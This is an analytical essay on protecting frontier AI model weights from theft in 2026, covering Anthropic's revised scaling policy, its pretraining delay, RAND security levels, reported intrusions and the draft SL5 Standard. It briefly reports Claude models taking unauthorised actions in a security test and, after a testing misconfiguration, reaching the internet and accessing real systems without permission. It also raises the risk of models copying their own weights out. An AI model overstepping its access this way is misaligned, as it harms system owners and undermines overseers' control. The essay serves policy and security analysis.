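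Rivals can also copy abilities by distillation, which weight security does little to prevent. In September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

But distillation requires the model's outputs. Once a company releases a model widely, a rival can collect these through ordinary accounts. If access is restricted, the rival needs an intruder or a dishonest partner, though the unauthorised group that gained access to Mythos Preview shows that this can happen. Distillation also takes time and may copy only some of the model's ability, while stolen weights give the thief all of it at once. The objection is therefore weakest before release, when theft may be the only quick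 way to get the model.

How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose defenders get a model that can find a certain set of software flaws some months before attackers do, then fix half of the remaining flaws in every period of the length shown on the left. The table gives the share of flaws still open when attackers get the model.

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | No delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
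|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 13% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 months | 100% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months | 100% | 84% | 71% | 50% |

If defenders fix flaws quickly, a six-month lead removes most of the danger, and a theft of the weights in the first week would lose nearly all of that benefit. The lead achieves much less if defenders are slow, and money might then do more good spent on faster repairs than on securing the weights. Project Glasswing was a bet that a limited group of defenders could fix enough flaws in time. However long the weights remain secure, flaws stay open if Anthropic's partners never look for them or users never install the updates.

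Software flaws suit this strategy better than weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a June executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NSA says the cryptography in some devices may be impossible to update, so their owners would have to replace the hardware.

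A lead of several months could therefore protect the companies that already know about the weaknesses, but most other organisations would need years. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can, and a later upgrade won't protect those copies. For that data, delay helps only if the secrets no longer matter by the time someone can read them.

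## 2026: Anthropic replaces fixed levels and delays a training run

Before 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the strictest measures depend on what other developers did. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a training run, mainly to improve weight security and alignment, although the policy did not require it to.

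### What version 3.0 changed

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now gives two lists of safeguards. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following this list unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

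This reasoning applies better to pauses than to weight security. A developer that pauses loses part of its lead without making its rivals' models any safer, but securing its weights protects them whatever its rivals do. Society benefits less from that security if rivals are careless with their own weights, though the reduction is smallest when the developer is in the lead, as Anthropic often was in 2026.

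The other big change was that Anthropic stopped defining future AI Safety Levels. It had found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", though it still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections. Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, including through stolen weights. To do this, the developer has to identify the attackers and explain why they would fail. This approach has an advantage for security, because attackers' tools improve and a company can complete a fixed list without being safe.

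The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might disagree about this and said it would be best for outside bodies to judge all of them. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks.

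An early outside review of such an argument came in May, when METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Outsiders could find the flaw because Anthropic had written down its reasoning, but by then the model had been in use for months.

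### The demands on weight security, row by row

The policy's main table has four thresholds. The version below includes only the parts relevant to model weights and uses the wording in force since July.

| Threshold | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
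| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | No level of weight security | Describe monitoring and risk in public reports |
| Automated research | Roughly SL4, with protection against insiders at every rank | Research into stronger security; log and analyse all critical development work |

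For known weapons, Anthropic's plan for itself goes further than its recommendation for the industry. Under the recommendation, companies would have to guard against opportunistic thieves, with measures such as central control of third-party software and updates. That resembles Anthropic's old ASL-2 standard, whereas ASL-3 is also meant to stop organised criminals. The recommendation looks too weak for its goal of keeping small teams from causing a catastrophe with stolen weights, because a criminal gang could get past these precautions and sell the weights to such a team.

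For new weapons, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. It thinks the industry needs enough security to make even a well-resourced group unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which it expects to mean roughly SL4. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. SL4 is meant to stop most of the standard operations of leading states, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out states that specifically target the company. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy and still leave a model that crossed this threshold exposed to the most capable thieves.

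The row on misaligned systems has no weight-security requirement, although it could cover the danger of a model copying its own weights out of the company. Its recommendations are to limit what AI systems can do inside the company, monitor them, and check whether they tend to deceive or sabotage.

The strictest recommendation is for automated research. A developer should be able to argue that theft wouldn't make anyone, including groups backed by the most capable states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic again equates this with roughly SL4. Like Google DeepMind's similar recommendation, this falls short of the SL5 needed against states' top-priority operations. The argument is therefore harder to make than the suggested level implies.

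The same row covers malicious insiders with the highest possible access, including the chief executive. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had stopped requiring its ASL-3 standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to record all critical development work centrally and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. That should help catch an insider who is preparing a theft. If the alert comes after the theft, the company will know who took the weights but won't be able to get them back.

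Both SL4 recommendations depend partly on who is bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, so participants would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This could save money if countries reached an agreement. But a state could sign one and still steal weights in secret, so a developer would need good evidence of compliance before lowering its defences.

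### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests had left it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies were also ambiguous, and they finished after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

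That explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to loosen its own duties. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in May 2025 and applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule the danger out. It described that upgrade as feasible and reasonably cheap.

Its second reason was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic wrote the original policy assuming that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help with the safeguards that one company could not provide. By February 2026, it thought that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that there had been little progress on safety at the federal level.

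The third reason, which concerns weight security directly, was Anthropic's fear that the safeguards it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. That judgement supports the decision not to promise SL5, but the security level in both of the policy's stricter rows is roughly SL4. RAND thought that confidential computing, an important part of SL4, was feasible in the near term. Anthropic may still have been right that it couldn't reach SL4 quickly by itself, but the RAND quotation about SL5 doesn't show that.

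Anthropic could have kept its fixed levels by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to state which protections it could not promise. Readers can now compare what the company thinks is necessary with what it plans to do. Under the old policy, they would have seen only the finished requirement and might not have known that Anthropic thought it was inadequate.

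### How the thresholds changed by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that doubled AI progress meant faster improvement in the models, not more productive researchers, and that it could still pause whenever it chose. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic.

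| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons: the help | Significant help for groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Replaces a scarce specialist for a well-resourced team, from design to use |
| New weapons: the damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or the company sees or expects doubled progress |

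The new weapons threshold is narrower in one way and wider in another. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that made the team much faster but couldn't replace the specialist might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the July one. However, the new threshold covers some attacks that the old one left out, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

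Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that path. The definition matters for weight security because it determines when the SL4 recommendation starts to apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains both revised thresholds and assesses the company's models as of 15 July. According to a news item carried by Webull, the company did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

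A less noticeable change affects models that Anthropic uses only internally. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover such a model if it posed significant extra risk under any of the four thresholds. By version 3.4, only extra risks from misalignment or automated research counted. Anthropic may have reasoned that its own staff are unlikely to use a model to build weapons. But a thief might, so outsiders would want to know how Anthropic protects an internal model with a new ability to help design them.

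There are now two ways to meet the AI research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress reaches twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. For the second, automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster progress, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

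Doubling the rate of progress squares the annual gain. In the policy's example, computation and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would give an 81-fold gain. At Anthropic's earlier estimate of 35-fold annual growth in effective compute, the same doubling would mean 1,225-fold growth. A sixfold safety buffer would then last three months instead of six, while a secure data centre would take as long to build as before.

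In August, the evidence suggested that Anthropic's models were close to this threshold. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the security aspects. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic said AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

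METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Under the policy's ninefold baseline, an acceleration of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, and 2 means an 81-fold gain. No current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, so a security requirement that begins at exactly 2 will start at a somewhat arbitrary moment.

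### The threshold met in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Zinner compared three versions of its filings for investors. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the AI research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

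The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had said that Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card assessed one model and the filing relied on a forecast. The forecast met the second part of the threshold, which applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" doubled progress.

For weight security, that was an improvement on the February wording, which required a model that already had the ability. With a forecast, a developer can start the slow security work before there is a dangerous model to steal. Anthropic said that waiting for measurements had sometimes meant finding out too late. OpenAI had allowed forecasts to trigger security work since 2023.

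However, the forecast makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic's security will be ready in time, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic had redacted them to avoid helping other developers speed up.

The threshold also required less in security than its seriousness suggests. Anthropic committed to completing its ambitious security research projects, setting up the central logs, assessing its models' alignment and publishing the results with outside review. It had already met its goal for finding weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical misuse on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. SL4 remained a recommendation for the whole industry. After announcing that it had met the threshold,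 the company was still "evaluating the implications".

Because Anthropic had met the threshold by forecast, it was also unclear whether the policy required an outside review. The policy makes a full review compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic had said that its rate of progress met the threshold but its newest released model did not. Read literally, the policy would require the review only once a qualifying model existed, which could be too late to correct a plan for protecting its weights.

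Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and some are careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which thieves have the most reason to target whichever company is slightly ahead.

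Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on the activation. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

### The delay announced on 30 November

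Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it produces the weights that later stages refine. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

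He added that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, an earlier pause of several weeks, reported by Nolan (2026) in September, followed two incidents in July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British security test. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing its models to safety work.

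Press reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training, which matches Amodei's essay. The summary of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delayed release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in general releases, which is a separate measure. The difference matters for theft because a company that postpones a release still has the finished weights on its servers, while one that postpones pretraining has no weights to steal yet.

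### Why set the condition before training

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities first and tightens security afterwards relies on the tests giving enough warning. It can avoid this by refusing to start training until its security reaches a chosen standard. It then doesn't need to predict which ability will appear, when, or how suddenly.

It still has to choose the standard without knowing what the model will be able to do, but a general forecast may be enough. For example, a company that expects its next models to speed up AI research already knows it should plan for theft by states, whether or not the model also turns out to be good at hacking. The company accepts a definite delay to avoid a possible danger, and it loses that time even if the model proves harmless.

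However, a fixed delay is different from a condition. Suppose a dangerous ability appears two months into training, security work continues throughout, and the chance of theft is 1% in each month of inadequate protection. The table shows what a six-week delay achieves, depending on how much security work remains on the original start date for training. Every input except the six-week delay is invented.

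| Security work remaining | Months exposed without delay | Months exposed with delay | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0 | Falls from 1% to 0% |
| 12 months | 10 | 8.6 | Falls from 9.6% to 8.3% |
| 30 months | 28 | 26.6 | Falls from 24.5% to 23.5% |
| 60 months | 58 | 56.6 | Falls from 44.2% to 43.4% |

Six weeks is enough to finish nearly completed work, such as tightening access or moving the weights to an existing system that is better guarded. The delay makes little difference if the company still has to build the facility. Requiring the company to wait until the security is in place would remove the exposure in every row, but the wait in the last row would be 60 months.

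Anthropic's delay is partly conditional. Johnson reports that Amodei may extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But when he announced the delay, Amodei didn't name a RAND level or the attackers the new standard is meant to stop. Outsiders will therefore see when training starts but can't check whether Anthropic met the standard or relaxed it.

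The delay also doesn't protect existing models. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. Even if Anthropic is sincere, further training during the delay could make its current models more dangerous, and their weights already exist and could be stolen.

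### How much six weeks is worth

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) said the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. He expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. He estimated that if Anthropic kept this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

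The delay gives the security team six more weeks before the next model's weights exist. If the danger comes from a later model, and research continues during the delay so that this model arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway, the team gains only the few days Lifland estimates. The delay therefore helps most if the next model is the one that makes the jump in dangerous abilities.

The same estimate weakens the claim that the delay set Anthropic back substantially. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay shortened Anthropic's lead over Chinese models by six weeks and a theft would erase all of it, the delay would have to reduce the chance of theft by 12 to 23 percentage points to preserve the lead on average. That is far more than the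 reductions in the table above. If Lifland is right that the delay set Anthropic back only two to three days, a reduction of about one point would be enough. This calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do and any gain in alignment.

The argument about acting alone also depends on the length of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely, but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended the position with rough odds. He argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone.

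The odds support a short delay more readily than a full stop. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of leading, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a delay lowered that 50% to 45%, it would break even by raising the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic leads from 80% to just over 82%. Better weight security could help by making it harder for a less careful developer to obtain the same model. These odds depend on Anthropic being the safer leader, which its critics dispute.

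Amodei's theory is that a leading company can get its rivals to match its safety standards, partly because good job candidates prefer to work there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its efforts to stay in front also push the others to go faster. For weight security, Amodei's theory would mean that rivals copy the delay or the new standard, but Anthropic hasn't published the standard, so they can't copy it.

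### Flexibility and weaker promises

In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz also argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. He accepted that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wanted companies to need a much stronger reason to change a rule when a model is about to cross the threshold. He expected Anthropic and its rivals to take their policies seriously but not literally, rewriting a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crossed it and acting on an obvious danger that the wording missed.

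In 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although it had no threshold for hacking, and delayed pretraining although no rule required it to. It also rewrote its novel weapons threshold as its models improved, and it hasn't yet said how it will respond to meeting its AI research threshold. Anthropic protected the weights in the first two cases by using good judgement, but a developer can't build a data centre on short notice when its executives become worried. Security work that takes years needs a commitment that lasts through changes in the company's leadership and finances.

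A stricter policy would not necessarily have included a detailed plan for protecting model weights against states. Even version 2.0 committed Anthropic only to ASL-3 as a minimum for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, although the company expected to need protection against states. The 2026 rewrite therefore gave up a general promise to stop, since there was no detailed plan to give up.

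Lifland doubts that any rule based on safety arguments can work yet, whether a company or a government applies it. He argues that the science of assessing risks is too immature to avoid contested judgements, and he would prefer to cap the computation companies may spend on AI research. A cap is easier to check, and by slowing progress it would give security teams more time. But it wouldn't specify what defences to build, and a company could comply while leaving its weights poorly guarded. Weight security is also easier to test than most parts of a safety argument, because a company can hire people to try to steal a decoy file. If they fail, that is good evidence that thieves of similar skill would fail too, but not that a state with far better thieves would.

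## 2026: Present security and what defence against states would take

On 4 December 2026, four days after Amodei announced the training delay, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. By then both companies had models that could find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic had also met a threshold at which it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, at least one level above either company's security.

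### Where the ratings come from

The rating comes from two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar judgement on the record. She said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

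An outside rating can cover the whole company, including offices, suppliers and staff, but its value depends on how much the reviewers saw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that RAND wrote the scale. Anyone can apply it, though, and two reviewers with different access could reach different levels. A single number also hides differences within a company, such as a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker defences.

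Anthropic's own account is the better evidence for the rating, because the company had little reason to understate its security. According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic falls somewhat short of that level by its own description.

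In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. If his guess and the new rating are both right, the two companies have risen less than one level in 34 months. This may understate their work, since attackers' tools also improved and a company must keep adding defences just to stay at the same level. Even so, the present pace doesn't suggest that SL5 will arrive by 2029.

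### What intruders reached

Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. In October, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside testers, which Cathedral disputed.

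Another case came to light in April through an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Nobody took weights or reached customer data or the core networks.

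Anthropic contained that breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but was slower to notice it. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. If a similar flaw had exposed the weights themselves, a thief could have copied a terabyte in two weeks, before any response began. That would have required about 830 kilobytes per second, a rate that an ordinary home connection can exceed.

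Both intrusions came through a third party, and so did one of the summer's accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models being tested without hacking safeguards reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside firm's testing environment, and then gained unauthorised access to real systems. None of these routes led to weights, but a state looking for a way in would start with the same suppliers and would have the resources to wait inside one of them.

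An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October in a case that involved no hacking. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. A hidden microphone can record conversations about plans and research ideas, but it can't copy a terabyte of model weights.

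A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that there is none. If ten teams try to reach a company's weights and all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is also evidence only about teams of that skill that stay within the law. Likewise, Cathedral's failure to reach any weights, if it tried to, doesn't show that the barrier around them is strong.

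### How far self-reports can be trusted

A company knows more about its own security than any outsider, and it can describe weaknesses that no intruder has found. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy includes a section on weight security and the company's most notable controls. But a company also decides what to leave out, and readers have to rely on whoever checks the rest.

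The checks so far have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review covered misaligned models, but reviewers assessing security on the same terms could judge only whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence. They could not check whether an engineer could steal the weights. METR expects future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

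The most informative assessment of weight security would combine all three kinds of evidence. Reviewers would read the company's private account of its weak points, then hire attackers to target them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises in which US agencies attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. Its author, Sella Nevo, led RAND's study of weight security, and the essay is the source of the Institute for Progress's plan for pilot data centres. Such exercises would test a company against attackers with abilities close to those of a hostile state. No published evidence yet comes from a test like this.

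### The SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is the most detailed public plan for defending weights against states. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and it quotes NIST's wording for each control before adding SL5's requirements. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve whichever actions an organisation chooses. SL5 applies the control to operations on protected weights and requires at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

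The draft has 43 controls in ten of NIST's families. The largest groups cover systems and communications (11 controls) and the supply chain (9). The draft is deliberately incomplete. The task force began with controls that companies must plan years ahead and will later add the ordinary ones, starting from a US Defense Department baseline for high-security systems. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic as contributors, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

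The design places one protected area inside another. The outer area is a network that has no connection to the outside world and can span several buildings. It contains weight enclaves, each in a single building, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen in these enclaves. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

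Researchers can work more freely in the outer network. Experiments that the model proposes, for instance, run there in a confined environment with few privileges. This division lets a company apply the strictest rules to a small area, but only if most research doesn't need the weights.

### Three controls in detail

Under the draft, purchase contracts for AI chips must specify security features such as memory that the rest of the computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, and a built-in identity that lets a chip prove it is running approved software. This control has the least room for delay because engineers must design these features into the silicon before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

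Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the computer's main processor, and that commercial security models leave out physical attacks. An attacker could also combine permitted operations in a sequence that leaks the weights, a problem nobody has fully solved. A company can partly address it without the chip maker's help by restricting the chip to large, pre-checked blocks of computation, though this makes the software more complicated.

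Vetting, by contrast, takes long because of the amount of screening the draft requires. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels add verified interviews with the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

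Only people at the top level may enter the rooms housing the SL5 network without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes nine staff working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The lead time depends on how fast the company can screen people. If it needs 240 and can clear 10 a month (both invented figures), screening takes 24 months, and hiring a better security chief in the last year won't shorten that much.

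The last of the three restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft calls for hardware that caps the outgoing rate, so that the limit holds even if an intruder defeats everything else and nobody notices. The cap is the size of the weights divided by the time a theft should take. If copying one terabyte should take three years, the cap is about 10.6 kilobytes per second. At 200 bytes per second per user, as in the earlier example, such an enclave could serve 53 people at once.

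Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to serve more users under the same cap. The enclave can remove a model's written reasoning and send out only the answer, which would raise the number of users from 53 to about 530 if reasoning made up 90% of the text. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would make the copy somewhat worse but cut the time needed to steal it from three years to nine months. The rule on signed code makes this harder, because the thief would need to run a program inside the enclave to do it.

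The cap itself needn't take long to install, but reorganising research around it would take longer. The task force mainly has in mind a company whose models do AI research, and such models produce a great deal of output. If 100,000 copies each sent out 20 bytes per second, the enclave would need 2 megabytes per second, enough to copy out a terabyte in under six days. To keep the cap lower, the company would have to move more of the work inside the enclave, where every program needs approval, or send out only experiment plans for less capable models to carry out. The draft leaves open what the limit should be.

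### Working back from a date

The draft says only that some controls take years, so the table uses invented lead times to show how the method works. One column shows when work on each control would have to start for it to be ready by January 2029. The other shows when the work would finish if the company started only after a test in July 2028 revealed a dangerous ability.

| Work | Lead time | Latest start for January 2029 | Finish if work starts in July 2028 |
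|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with the security features | 36 months | January 2026 | July 2031 |
| Shielded building | 30 months | July 2026 | January 2031 |
| Vetted staff | 24 months | January 2027 | July 2030 |
| Signed-code tools and outgoing data caps | 12 months | January 2028 | July 2029 |

The start dates don't depend on which ability comes next. Automated research, hacking and codebreaking would all attract states, and protecting any of them would take the same chips, walls and staff. The company only has to expect that at least one of them will arrive around 2029. This is a much easier forecast than those that failed in 2026, when Anthropic had no threshold for hacking and no company had published one for codebreaking. Anthropic listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its August assessment of misalignment risk.

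The method still requires some prediction. Thiergart and colleagues let a company choose which parts of the US standard for secure government facilities to follow, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage, escape by AI systems and the theft of research ideas. The full standard includes requirements for walls that prevent eavesdropping and shielding against radio signals. Since builders should design the shielding in from the start, a company unsure which dangers it will face should build for the wider set. The extra protection costs money, but so would rebuilding later, which would also take up the years that the plan was meant to save.

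By these invented figures, the latest start dates for the chips and the building have already passed. A company that began both in January 2027 would have the building in July 2029 and the chips in January 2030. For the six months in between, it could use the pre-checked blocks of computation on existing chips, which would give weaker protection but far better than none.

For the long term, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of goals that accompanies its policy, includes ambitious research projects on security against the strongest attackers. Research suits problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as recognising training data that an attacker has poisoned, but it is a poor substitute for security measures that are already understood. Even if a project showed how to build a better enclave, the company would still need a secure building and vetted staff. Without a target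 security level and a date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has started the work with the longest lead times.

### Protecting the ideas as well

A state that can't copy a model may try to copy the methods behind it, known as algorithmic insights, and train its own. A RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026, therefore takes the same approach to these insights as the earlier work took to weights. It lists 44 ways to steal them and sets out five levels of security. Thiergart and colleagues also extend SL5 protection to research, software and the model's inputs and outputs.

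Enclaves and limits on outgoing data do little to protect ideas, which can leak through a short document or a conversation. The remaining defences are mostly vetting, soundproof rooms and sharing ideas with fewer people.

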